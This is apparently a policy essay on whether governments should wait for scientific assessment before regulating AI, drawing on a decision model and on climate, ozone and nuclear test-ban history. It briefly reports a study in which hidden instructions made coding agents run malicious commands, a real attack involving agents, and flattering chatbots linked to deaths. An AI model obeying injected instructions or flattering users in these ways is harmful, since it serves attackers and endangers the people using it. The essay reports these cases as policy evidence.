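Speed matters because it affects r. Suppose the loss, if it comes, is equally likely to strike at any time in the next ten years, and rules prevent it only once they are in force. A one-year wait then makes r 10%, slightly above the limit for a danger with a probability of 10%. A six-year wait makes r 60%, far above that limit. For a danger with a probability of 1%, both waits are acceptable. If AI progress makes the loss likely to come sooner, r is higher for the same wait.

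The cost of the rule, C, matters just as much. At a probability of 10%, raising C from 10 to 50 raises the limit from 9% to 45%. It can make sense to adopt a low-cost measure this year and put off a high-cost one against the same risk, so whether to act now is usually too broad a question.

### When early rules fail or research settles nothing

The model favors early action because it assumes that the rule works. Suppose a rule written today would prevent only half of the loss because it aims at the wrong thing, while a rule written after the research would prevent all of the loss that was still avoidable. At a probability of 10%, governments should then wait unless more than 59% of the loss would become unavoidable, up from 9% under the original assumption. This increase is the strongest argument for doing the science first.

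But the higher limit depends on governments being unable to change the half-effective rule. If they can repair it at no cost once they learn the truth, the limit falls back to 18%, because the rule halves the damage in the meantime.

Early rules may also do harm. The UN Panel reports that AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, and that thousands of patients at risk have kept their sight as a result. If a careless rule delayed tools like this, people would lose their sight. Adding 20 units of such harm to the original example raises the limit from 9% to 29%.

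The model also favors waiting by assuming that the research will settle the question. If there is only a 50% chance that it will, and governments otherwise have to decide after the wait with the same odds as before, the 9% limit falls to 4.5%. If there is no chance, the limit falls to zero, because waiting only delays the decision.

This is a realistic worry for AI, because even an assessor whom a company invites in may be unable to share the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind them. METR also said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations,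 so full publication might not have settled the question.

### Option value and precaution

Economists have studied this kind of decision since the 1970s. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, considered choices that nobody can undo, such as flooding a valley to build a dam. If better information is coming, keeping the valley for now has value, even when current estimates slightly favor the dam. This value is called option value (strictly, quasi-option value), and it disappears once somebody makes the irreversible choice.

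Both sides in the AI dispute can use this argument, because a government gives up an option whether it signs a treaty it cannot easily leave or lets a dangerous capability spread. Robert Pindyck discussed the same conflict in environmental policy in 2000. The money sunk into a policy is a reason to delay, lasting environmental damage is a reason to hurry, and it is impossible to tell from theory alone which reason is stronger.

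Suppose, in the simple model, that governments could recover 80% of the cost of a rule by repealing it when the danger proved unreal. At a probability of 10%, the limit would fall to 1.8%, from 9% when they can recover nothing, and governments should almost never wait. Option value therefore favors acting early when the rule is easy to repeal and the harm is permanent, and waiting when the rule is permanent and the harm is easy to repair. When both are permanent, the choice depends on estimates of the probabilities.

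The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to turn such reasoning into law. Under the version that governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, "lack of full scientific certainty" is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. The declaration covers only the environment, so people who apply the principle to AI are arguing by analogy.

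If the analogy holds, the Rio version contradicts the strong form of the assessment-first position, at least for irreversible harms. But it requires less than its reputation suggests. Governments don't have to act on every conceivable danger, and a measure has to be cost-effective, which nobody can judge without some estimate of the risk. In terms of the simple model, the Rio version bars governments from treating p as zero just because they haven't measured it.

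Some people defend a stronger version, under which developers must prove that a technology is safe before anyone may use it. Cass Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005) argues that strong versions are incoherent, because regulation creates risks too, and anyone who applied the principle consistently would have to forbid both the technology and the rule against it. This objection seems right, but it does not apply to the Rio version, which allows weighing one risk against another.

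### Capability is not harm

The lag calculation concerns only what AI systems can do on tests, which may be just loosely connected to the effects on people that governments care about.

Even the relationship between task length and difficulty is uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and found that tasks which take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard for AI. Getting from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A system with an eightfold longer horizon isn't necessarily eight times as capable, and it certainly isn't eight times as dangerous.

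In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the fullest case that AI's abilities translate slowly into impact. By "normal" they mean that AI is not like a separate species or a highly autonomous superintelligence, and that people should not treat it as one. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

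*AI as Normal Technology* divides the spread of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion, according to a summary by the law journal Jotwell. Training a better language model is invention, building a useful legal research tool with it is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool widely is diffusion. Most recent progress in generative AI has been invention. The later stages depend on how fast people and organisations change their habits, and better models do not speed that up very much. In a slide presentation of the same argument, Narayanan adds that there is a big gap between models and products, and that tests of a model do not show whether the products are useful.

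If they are right, r is smaller than the lag calculation suggests. A system could become eight times as capable on paper in a year while offices, hospitals and factories barely changed, and governments would have time to watch the effects appear. The UN Panel partly agrees. It describes a chain from technology through access, adoption and diffusion to economic outcomes, slowed by costs, uncertainty and resistance. But it also calls the pace of adoption unprecedented, and reports that over a billion people now use conversational AI every week. These findings are compatible, because someone can adopt AI by asking a chatbot for recipes without changing how any company works.

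The normal-technology argument is much stronger for mass unemployment than for cyberattacks or engineered pandemics. Mass unemployment requires thousands of firms to reorganize their work, but a cyberattack requires only one group of criminals with access to a capable model. An engineered pandemic would require one group with enough skill and access to a model and a laboratory. Slow diffusion through the economy would not protect anyone from these two risks, although getting access to a laboratory might still be a serious obstacle for the second. Narayanan and Kapoor also favor resilience, meaning that governments take steps now to limit the damage from unexpected developments.

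*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, argues that people like the essay mainly because they want it to be true, and that it underrates how different superintelligent AI would be. The argument about motives is unhelpful, since one could say something similar about people who enjoy predictions of doom. The substantive disagreement is over whether AI will ever act autonomously enough to skip the slow human stages. Nobody has observed that yet, so each side is relying on expectations.

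The two authors still hold their view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they answer common misunderstandings, compare their essay with the much faster *AI 2027* scenario, and announce a book due in 2027. Newsroom America, citing *MIT Technology Review*, reported that in November 2026 Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. He said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

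The results he was responding to partly support him. METR had asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. AI companies can train a model intensively wherever a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but this is harder for work that depends on judgment. However, a computer can also check whether a hacking attempt succeeded, so models' weak judgment may not be much reassurance about cybersecurity.

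### How much do forecasters disagree?

Companies' own data pose the most direct challenge to the argument from speed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, compares forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside their firms. On real research work, AI models completed tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with 80% success. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as high as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as high as the Google figure.

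A gap of this kind matters to the lag calculation only if real-world ability and ability on tests double at different rates. Naam says that real-world ability doubles more slowly, and that the task length at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. This evidence covers only a few months at one company, but if the real doubling time were, for example, two years, a one-year lag would mean growth of about 40% instead of 8-fold. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* also objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic, and warns against reading too much into even the more modest figures for 80% success.

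Evidence from Anthropic suggests that progress may instead be speeding up. METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research, but Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. If METR is right, the doubling time could keep shrinking, and governments that plan around a four-month estimate may have less time than they expect.

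Individual forecasts have also underestimated the pace of progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* revisits its author's guess, made early in 2026, that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. It concludes that the guess was probably too low, because a month later METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about 5 for the previous leader.

Forecasts further ahead are even less certain. METR's note on the limits of its measure discusses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In that model, a single assumption about how quickly growth will accelerate can move the arrival of a fully automated AI programmer from 2028 to 2050, and METR says there is little data to base it on. A six-year assessment begun in 2026 would finish in 2032, four years after the earlier date and eighteen years before the later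 one, so governments cannot tell from the forecasts whether it would come far too late or in plenty of time.

Such disagreement is a reason to wait for more research only if the research can reduce it before the dates in question. More data from inside companies could probably show within a year or two whether Naam is right about real-world tasks. It is harder to imagine a study that would establish in advance whether AI will eventually act on its own in dangerous ways.

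### Which risks can wait?

The case for waiting is probably strongest for jobs. The UN Panel cites US data showing that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others. Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel takes this as evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. An international rule on AI and employment written today would have to assume one of these results. Statistics offices will keep collecting data, the effects should build up over years, and each country can help its own workers in the meantime without a treaty. Some young people will miss out on a start to their careers while governments wait, so r is not zero, but it is unlikely to be close to one.

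AI help with biological weapons is nearly the opposite case. The size of the added risk is still unclear, and researchers cannot ethically run the experiment that would settle it. A single attack could cause most of the loss before any rule existed. Postponing a very expensive measure would still be reasonable if the added risk turned out to be tiny. But to justify postponing every measure, a government would have to believe that the probability of an attack is extremely low or that a clear answer is coming soon, and current evidence doesn't seem to justify either belief.

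It is harder to judge whether waiting is reasonable for loss of control, because people disagree about p by far more than the factor of ten in the table. If p is one in a million, waiting is the better choice in the model almost regardless of the other numbers, but if p is 10%, even a year's delay is hard to defend when cheap measures are available. A government that accepts the 10% estimate and still prefers to wait should be able to name the finding it is waiting for and the date after which it will stop waiting.

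## Did science come first in climate, ozone and nuclear-test agreements?

Both sides in the AI dispute appeal to earlier treaties. People who want an assessment first can point out that the IPCC published its first report before governments signed a climate treaty. People who favor early action can reply that governments limited ozone-destroying chemicals before anyone had shown that they were already thinning the ozone layer. Both claims are true, because governments can have plenty of science and still lack the answer that matters most. The clearest case of a government insisting on that answer before agreeing to act is the dispute over underground nuclear tests, where the technical doubts turned out to be largely mistaken and testing continued for decades.

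### Climate: a quick first report and slow treaties

At the 1985 Villach conference, scientists concluded that the combined effect of all greenhouse gases could equal that of a doubling of carbon dioxide before the middle of the 21st century. According to the International Science Council, they expected warming greater than any in human history and warned against planning investments as if the climate would stay the same. They made this forecast before anyone had shown that people had caused the warming already recorded.

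In June 1988 about 300 people, mostly invited experts, met in Toronto and called for the world to cut its emissions to about 20% below the 1988 level by 2005. Emissions in 2005 were more than a third above the 1988 level, according to *International Cooperation* (2026), a history from the American Institute of Physics.

Governments created the IPCC later in 1988, partly to keep control of scientific advice. AIP calls the Reagan administration its principal architect. Parts of the administration wanted a climate treaty, while conservatives feared what a small independent group of experts might say if left in charge. Reports needed the consent of every participating government, a rule that AIP says was intended as a "recipe for paralysis". It did not paralyze the IPCC, probably because nearly all the delegates were scientists, who expected anyone raising an objection to give a credible reason.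 If this account of the motives is right, some founders of the IPCC, the usual model for assessing AI, hoped it would cause delay.

The IPCC completed its first report in 1990, after only two years. The panel was certain that human emissions were strengthening the greenhouse effect, but it said that the warming so far could be natural and did not expect observations to settle the question for another decade or more. Governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992 anyway, and included a clause on scientific uncertainty much like the one in the Rio Declaration.

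| Agreement | What the IPCC had most recently found | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention (1992) | Warming fits the models but could be natural (1990) | To avoid dangerous interference with the climate, without binding cuts |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | The balance of evidence suggests a human influence (1995) | Binding cuts for industrialized countries, averaging about 5% below 1990 levels |
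| Paris Agreement (2015) | Humans are extremely likely to be the main cause (2013) | Pledges from nearly every country, each choosing its own target |

Climate commitments became much broader as the scientific findings became firmer, but they did not become stricter. Countries had a legal duty to meet their targets under Kyoto but not under Paris. This suggests that the science was not the main obstacle. Five months before Kyoto, the US Senate voted 95–0 against signing any climate treaty that set no limits for developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. These objections were about fairness and cost, and a better assessment of the climate would not have answered them.

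So the delay was mostly political, although it is hard to separate the politics from the science completely. Opponents of climate treaties also disputed the science, sometimes with money from fossil-fuel companies, which was easier while the IPCC was still hedging. AIP credits the IPCC's increasingly dire reports with driving governments towards the Paris Agreement. This is a good reason to repeat assessments while governments negotiate, but little reason to postpone the negotiations, since the 1992 convention provided the framework for both later agreements.

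Later IPCC reports have taken much longer than two years. The sixth cycle ran from 2015 to 2023 and the seventh should end in 2029 or 2030, according to *Potential futures for the IPCC’s approach to artificial intelligence*, by Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues. The reports take this long partly because they are so large. The sixth assessment had more than 700 selected authors and thousands of reviewers, covered tens of thousands of articles, and ran to about 8,000 pages.

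Politics also explains some of the time IPCC reports take. Buck and colleagues argue that the IPCC exists both to summarize the literature and to produce a consensus that governments accept as legitimate, and that hundreds of researchers reach a shared understanding through debate. Oweke adds that approving the reports has become harder as climate change has become more politicized. Reading papers faster would therefore save only part of the time.

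### Ozone: the limits came before the proof

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, threatened the ozone layer. CFCs last for decades and drift high into the atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them up and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so a small amount can do a lot of damage. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and more people get skin cancer.

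The United States started acting on the theory within a few years. According to Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, the 1977 Clean Air Act amendments made action on ozone the default despite scientific uncertainty.

Meanwhile researchers tested each step of the theory. They found CFCs in the upper atmosphere in the predicted quantities and observed the key chlorine compound directly, according to *Synthesis of the Reports of the Scientific, Environmental Effects, and Technology* (1999), a history by the UN Environment Programme's expert panels. But in 1985 they still could not distinguish any ozone loss caused by CFCs from natural variation. They predicted substantial losses in the coming decades if emissions kept growing, and a recovery that would take decades to centuries. The US National Academy of Sciences had lowered its estimate of the eventual loss from roughly 16%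 in 1979 to between 2% and 4% in 1984, so a government could reasonably have thought the problem was shrinking.

In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which provided for research, cooperation and monitoring but did not limit any chemical, as IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* explains. Two months later, British scientists published their discovery of a hole in the ozone layer that opened over Antarctica each spring, according to Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks*. The discovery was alarming, but nobody had predicted a hole there, and some scientists thought air currents or the solar cycle might explain it.

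Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while this was still unresolved. They agreed to freeze production and consumption of the main CFCs and then halve them by the end of the century. Benedick (2005), who had led the American negotiators, told the US Senate that the treaty imposed substantial short-term costs to prevent dangers that rested on theories rather than proven facts. He had some reason to present his own treaty as bold, but UNEP also describes the predicted impacts as still largely in the future. *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (2023) treats both ozone agreements as applications of the precautionary principle.

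The CFC manufacturer DuPont told Congress in 1987 that the science was not yet conclusive, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. DuPont was correct, but governments went ahead with the agreement anyway.

Much stronger evidence arrived six months after countries signed the Montreal Protocol. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists organized by NASA and other agencies, reported that ozone had declined over the northern hemisphere and that man-made chlorine was the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. DuPont announced within days that it would stop making CFCs. In July 1989 the treaty's scientific panel agreed on the cause of the hole and found that ozone over part of the northern hemisphere had fallen by 3% to 5% since 1969 (UNEP 1989).

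### How the ozone treaty allowed for being wrong

Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol required governments to reassess the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that. At least a year before each review, they had to appoint panels of experts on the science, the environmental effects, the technology and the economics. The panels had a year to report, but they did not make the decisions. UNEP describes this as a deliberate separation of assessment from politics.

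Governments could then tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty. If they failed to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that accounted for at least half of consumption could decide. The new limits bound every member without another round of ratification. Adding a new chemical was slower because it required an amendment that countries had to ratify. In 1990 governments replaced the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for industrialized countries forward to 1996.

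This made it easier for governments that disagreed about the science to sign the same text in 1987. Governments that doubted the theory had agreed to a freeze and a gradual cut, and could argue for looser limits at the first review if the theory failed, while those that thought the limits much too weak could accept them because stronger ones might follow within three years. The freeze also slowed the problem's growth while the scientists worked.

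However, the treaty's reviews have only had to tighten limits, because the evidence became more alarming after 1987. If CFCs had turned out to be mostly harmless, companies would already have invested in replacements and officials would have built careers on the issue, so nobody knows how easily governments would have relaxed the treaty. An AI treaty with scheduled reviews might also be easier to tighten than to loosen, so people who worry about needless rules could fairly ask for an expiry date as well.

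Dialogue Earth finds little evidence that public fear and ready substitutes explain the ozone agreement's success. In an American poll taken a few months after the signing, ozone ranked 14th out of 28 environmental problems. Substitutes were scarce in 1985, and testing new ones for safety looked expensive. Even so, governments were asking a few chemical companies to replace a few products, which is far easier than replacing fossil fuels.

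The Montreal Protocol is a good precedent for acting before the main scientific question is settled. It gives little support for acting without science, because governments already had a decade of research, several assessments and a theory precise enough to test.

### Nuclear tests: could anyone catch a cheat?

Governments already knew that nuclear weapons were dangerous, so they asked scientists the narrower question of whether a country could break a test ban undetected.

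The 1958 argument over the timing of nuclear test ban talks was much like the present one over AI. President Eisenhower refused to hold political talks until scientists had agreed on a monitoring system. According to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, called technical talks a deliberate delay and said that experts could not solve political problems. Khrushchev gave way, and the Conference of Experts met in Geneva that July.

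Tests in the air and the sea were fairly easy to detect. Underground explosions were harder because they look like earthquakes on a seismograph, and the experts had data from only one contained underground nuclear test, of 1.7 kilotons. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. The conference settled on a British plan for 160 to 170 land posts, which was supposed to identify the same percentage at five kilotons (Richards and Zavales, 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*). By late August, scientists from both blocs had agreed that a workable system was feasible.

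The agreement lasted about four months. In January 1959 the Americans presented data from new underground tests and said that the threshold was closer to 20 kilotons than five. Experts met again in November and split along national lines. They fitted different formulas to the same explosions:

- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

Here M is the seismic magnitude and Y is the explosion's yield in kilotons. The two formulas agree at about 45 kilotons but differ more as yields get smaller, and a country cheating on a test ban would prefer small explosions. At one kiloton, log Y is zero, so the Americans expected a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviets 4.2. A weaker signal is easier to confuse with an earthquake. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were larger than a one-kiloton explosion, while the Soviets eventually estimated 3,000.

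The Soviets and Americans disagreed partly about which readings to use. The Soviets left out stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometers from the explosion, where seismic waves are weak, and the Americans kept them. Both choices were defensible, and each happened to suit the government of the scientists who made it. At least one scientist didn't fit this pattern. Hans Bethe, an American physicist, supported a ban but helped present the theory that a country could muffle a test up to 300-fold by setting off the bomb in a huge cavern.

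In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground. The treaty does not mention verification, because governments assumed that their own equipment was good enough to detect the tests they had banned. Doubts about seismology were an important reason for leaving out underground tests, but the final dispute over a complete ban was about the number of inspections on Soviet territory. Kennedy wanted 8 to 10 a year and Khrushchev offered 2 to 3. Scientists can estimate how many suspicious tremors will occur each year, but deciding how many can go uninspected is a political judgment.

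Over the next three decades, governments carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. These tests showed that monitoring had been much better than the negotiators believed. In 1959 an American seismologist had told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. According to Richards and Zavales, it was clear by the early 1970s that the true number was about zero. By the late 1960s, they also found, monitoring had reached the level the United States wanted in 1963, but a complete ban took until 1996.

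American officials in 1963 could not have known this, and research they paid for produced much of the improvement. US support for basic seismology had been about $0.7 million a year before an expert panel recommended some $18 million, plus extra for test explosions. It was reasonable to wait a few years for the results of such a program. But it is hard to blame seismology for the lack of a treaty for almost thirty years after the program had succeeded.

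### Preparing before anyone wanted a treaty

In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts, mostly seismologists, at Sweden's suggestion. There was little or no political interest in a complete ban on nuclear tests, according to *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017), a briefing from VERTIC, a London organization that works on treaty verification. The group's modest task was to specify what an international monitoring system would need.

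The group worked for 20 years with members from both Cold War blocs. At first, each country's analysts read their seismograms by eye and sent the measurements by telex. The group then ran worldwide trials of the system in 1984 and 1991 and began a third in 1995, each more demanding than the last (Console, 2025, *The GSE Story*). Ringdal (1996), who had been the group's scientific secretary, gave it much of the credit for making seismic monitoring the most developed of the four technologies planned for the treaty.

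When governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the 1990s, they therefore had a tested design for much of the monitoring. VERTIC concludes that experts can prepare for a treaty before negotiations begin, even when no government has promised to negotiate. This seems right, and it appeals to both sides of the AI dispute, since early preparation gives scientists time without asking governments to stop talking. But preparation did not create the political will for the test ban, which probably owed more to the end of the Cold War. The treaty is still not in force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so.

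### Do experts help governments agree?

In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas gave the best-known argument that scientific experts can help governments reach agreement. He described "epistemic communities", networks of recognized experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and values that lead them to want similar policies. Governments turn to such experts when they are unsure what is in their interest. If the same network advises several governments, or its members take jobs inside them, the governments' positions may converge. Haas used the ozone negotiations as an example, in which atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials at UNEP and the US Environmental Protection Agency pressed for limits on CFCs.

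The experts Haas studied brought governments together, which proponents of assessment first could cite, but they did so by pressing for action before there was proof. They also shared values as well as factual beliefs. A panel of scientists who agree on the evidence but want different policies would not be an epistemic community in his sense.

Daniel Sarewitz argued nearly the opposite in *How Science Makes Environmental Controversies Worse* (2004). In his account, complex problems involve many scientific fields, each producing legitimate facts about a different part of the problem, so people with conflicting values can all find sound facts to support what they already wanted. More research gives every side more facts to choose from, and they argue about uncertainty when their real disagreement is over who should bear which burdens. One of his examples is a planned nuclear waste site in Nevada,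 where further study left scientists less sure how fast water moved through the rock. He concluded that people should argue about their values openly and settle the political question first, and that science can then help them carry out the decision.

The seismologists of 1959 fit this description well. Kyoto does too, because no amount of climate research would have removed the Senate's objections. But Sarewitz's argument is less convincing about the technical disputes, since seismologists eventually found out how many earthquakes look like bombs. The ozone case fits his argument even less, because new research in 1988 quickly brought governments and even DuPont closer together.

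I think the two describe different conflicts, and which one applies depends on how large the conflict over values is. Ozone loss threatened people in almost every country, and the cost of preventing it was modest. A complete test ban would have required rivals to give up something they thought they needed to survive.

AI probably includes conflicts of both kinds. Few governments want criminals to have better tools for cyberattacks, so shared evidence about those tools might help them agree. Whether to slow down the leading AI companies is much more divisive, and experts have no common view on it. Some critics expect an IPCC for AI to produce a false consensus. By Haas's definition, AI researchers currently form several epistemic communities, and governments can choose the one they like.

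### Where the comparison with AI fails

CFCs had the same chemistry in 1987 as in 1974, so later studies could build on earlier ones. The physics of seismic waves did not change either, and the monitoring network experts proposed in 1958 would have been useful for decades. AI systems, by contrast, change within months. If the time horizons of leading models keep doubling every four to seven months, they will double about 7 to 12 times in four years, the longest gap the Montreal Protocol allows between reviews. An AI treaty with the same review schedule could spend most of each cycle regulating systems that people no longer use.

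Forecasting is also harder for AI. Climate scientists have large datasets and models they can test against past temperatures, but according to *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*, AI researchers have no widely accepted method for long-term forecasts. The ozone negotiators could rely on an unproven theory because it made specific predictions that researchers could check, but there is no comparable theory of how humans might lose control of an AI system.

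Companies also hold much of the evidence. In 2023 industry produced 51 notable AI models and universities produced 15, according to the same essay, and a review found that the major developers published almost nothing about their models' effects. Companies employ many of the people who could interpret this evidence. In 2011, 42% of new AI PhD graduates stayed in academia, but by 2022 fewer than 20% did, and over 70% went to industry.

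The ozone panels relied on companies for some information too, but anyone with the right instrument can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 scientists noticed that one banned CFC was declining more slowly than expected, and they later traced much of the excess to eastern China. A seismograph in Sweden detected a Soviet underground nuclear test in 1961. An AI model that behaves dangerously in a company's internal test leaves no such trace outside the company. Governments could give an AI panel the same review schedule as the ozone panels, but without access to the companies' systems it would often be unable to check their claims.

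## How fast can an international scientific assessment of AI be made?

Both AI bodies have produced assessments much faster than the IPCC, which needs five to seven years for each one. The UN Panel wrote its first report in four months and a shorter one, on a single incident, in about two. But faster writing can't fix delays or gaps in the underlying research. Some of the research in these reports was already a year or two old, and several important questions stayed open because nobody had done the studies.

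| Publication | Starting point | Released | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, interim version | Bletchley summit, November 2023 | May 2024 | 6 to 7 months |
| First full edition | Bletchley summit, November 2023 | January 2025 | almost 15 months |
| First Key Update | First full edition | October 2025 | 8 to 9 months |
| Second edition | First full edition | February 2026 | 12 months |
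| UN Panel, preliminary report | First meeting, 3 March 2026 | 1 July 2026 | 120 days |
| UN Panel, first thematic brief | Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July 2026 | 21 September 2026 | 67 days |

The times are only roughly comparable because they are measured from different starting points. For example, the team behind the first Key Update presumably didn't spend the whole eight months on it.

Nearly all of these publications came out just before a political meeting. The interim version and the two full editions of the International AI Safety Report preceded AI summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The preliminary report came five days before the Global Dialogue in Geneva. The thematic brief came on the eve of the UN General Assembly's general debate, according to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. The experts seem to have worked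 quickly by limiting each publication to what they could finish by a fixed date.

### Why a yearly report was too slow

The International AI Safety Report was out of date almost as soon as it appeared. The January 2025 edition included a note from Bengio about OpenAI's o3 model, whose first test results came out after the authors stopped writing in December.

In October, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl announced the first Key Update, a shorter report between editions, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. They argued that the field was moving too fast for one annual report to capture. A second update, on safeguards and risk management, followed in November.

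The main news in October was about reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. In January these models were new and their implications uncertain. By October developers were training all the major general-purpose models to do this, and scores on hard tests had risen a lot. The table extends the comparison to the UN Panel's figures from July 2026.

| Test | Around January 2025 | October 2025 | Mid-2026 |
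|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from over 100 fields) | 5% | 25% | 45% |
| FrontierMath (problems that take experts hours or days) | 10% | 25% | 88% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | 75% | 85% | 95% |

The two groups disagree about where the scores started. The UN Panel puts the best FrontierMath score in January 2025 at 19% and the starting score for Humanity's Last Exam at 8%. They may have used different versions of the tests or different sources. The scores rose either way, but the exact size of the jumps is unreliable when the two reports are combined, as they are in the table.

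Bengio and colleagues noted that most of the 2025 gains did not require larger training runs. This matters for rules based on the computing power used in training, such as the American 10²⁶ threshold. A government drafting such a rule from the January edition in the summer of 2025 would not have known how much developers were gaining in other ways.

The risks had changed too. In one study, the share of real software vulnerabilities that leading models could exploit on the first attempt rose from under 10% to almost 30% during 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all released models with extra protections because they could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, though they had not shown that the models were dangerous.

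Economic effects had changed much less. Bengio and colleagues found limited effects on the overall labor market and mixed evidence on productivity, and AI systems still failed most tasks in realistic tests of work such as customer service. An official who relied on the January edition in October would have been badly out of date about mathematics and hacking, but probably not about jobs. Some chapters need an update every few months, while others could go years without one.

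The February 2026 edition concentrated on emerging risks. That month, Bengio cited autonomous agents as a change since the previous edition, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). Agents can now work for long periods, use passwords and the internet, and interact with each other, all of which reduce human oversight. Within five months, agents at OpenAI had done all of these things in a real attack.

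### The UN Panel took longer to set up than to report

Governments agreed to create the UN Panel in September 2024, and it first met about 17 months later. Setting up the Panel therefore took more than four times as long as writing its report. When the General Assembly appointed the members, Guterres said that AI was "racing ahead" and that the Panel would supply the independent scientific insight that had been missing, according to Euronews (2026). Diplomacy took most of the time, and governments should not have to repeat it unless they let the Panel lapse.

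The preliminary report covers seven domains, including AI science, the economy, human rights, child safety and governance. The UN Panel concluded that institutions built to oversee chatbots and similar software don't fit AI agents, which act in the world without a human in the loop. It cited a study in which attackers got coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts by hiding instructions in material the agents read. The Panel also found that additional training can make a model up to 51% more persuasive, and that models' false claims persuade people as well as true ones do. It linked several deaths to chatbots that flatter and agree with their users.

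Bengio summarized the larger risks by saying science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). He was describing a lack of evidence and did not say that such harm was likely.

Much other evidence was also missing. Nobody measures AI's energy and water use in a standard way across a system's whole life. Researchers have documented chatbots' effects on some individuals, but mostly at single points in time, and they don't know how these effects add up across a society. The risks from many agents interacting are also poorly understood. These gaps were easy to report, so the UN Panel could do it quickly, but more time would not let it summarize studies that don't exist.

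The Standard reports that the Panel plans a more comprehensive report next year. If it is ready for the Global Dialogue in May 2027, it will have taken about 14 months from the Panel's first meeting, nearly the same as the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report. So a first full assessment seems to take a little over a year when governments do not have to approve it. The IPCC's first report took only two years.

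### How old the evidence is when someone reads it

The UN Panel's 120 days measure only the time it spent on the report. When an official reads an assessment, the age of the evidence in it is roughly

R + W + S

Here R is the age of the studies when the experts start work, W is the time they spend writing and reviewing, and S is the time since publication.

R can be large. In July 2026 the UN Panel reported that about a third of teachers used AI, but the figure was from 2024. For AI's ability to do AI research, the Panel cited test results that newer systems had probably already beaten and warned readers to treat them as "a floor, not a ceiling".

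Suppose the studies are on average 12 months old when work starts, writing takes 4 months, and each yearly report is on average 6 months old when officials consult it. The evidence they use is then 22 months old on average. Cutting the writing time from five years to four months would have removed more than four and a half years of delay. Cutting it further, to two months, would save only two of the 22 months, while publishing twice a year would save three.

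These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the AI bodies have already gained most of what they can from writing faster. Governments would now get fresher evidence mainly by paying for quicker research and getting data from companies sooner.

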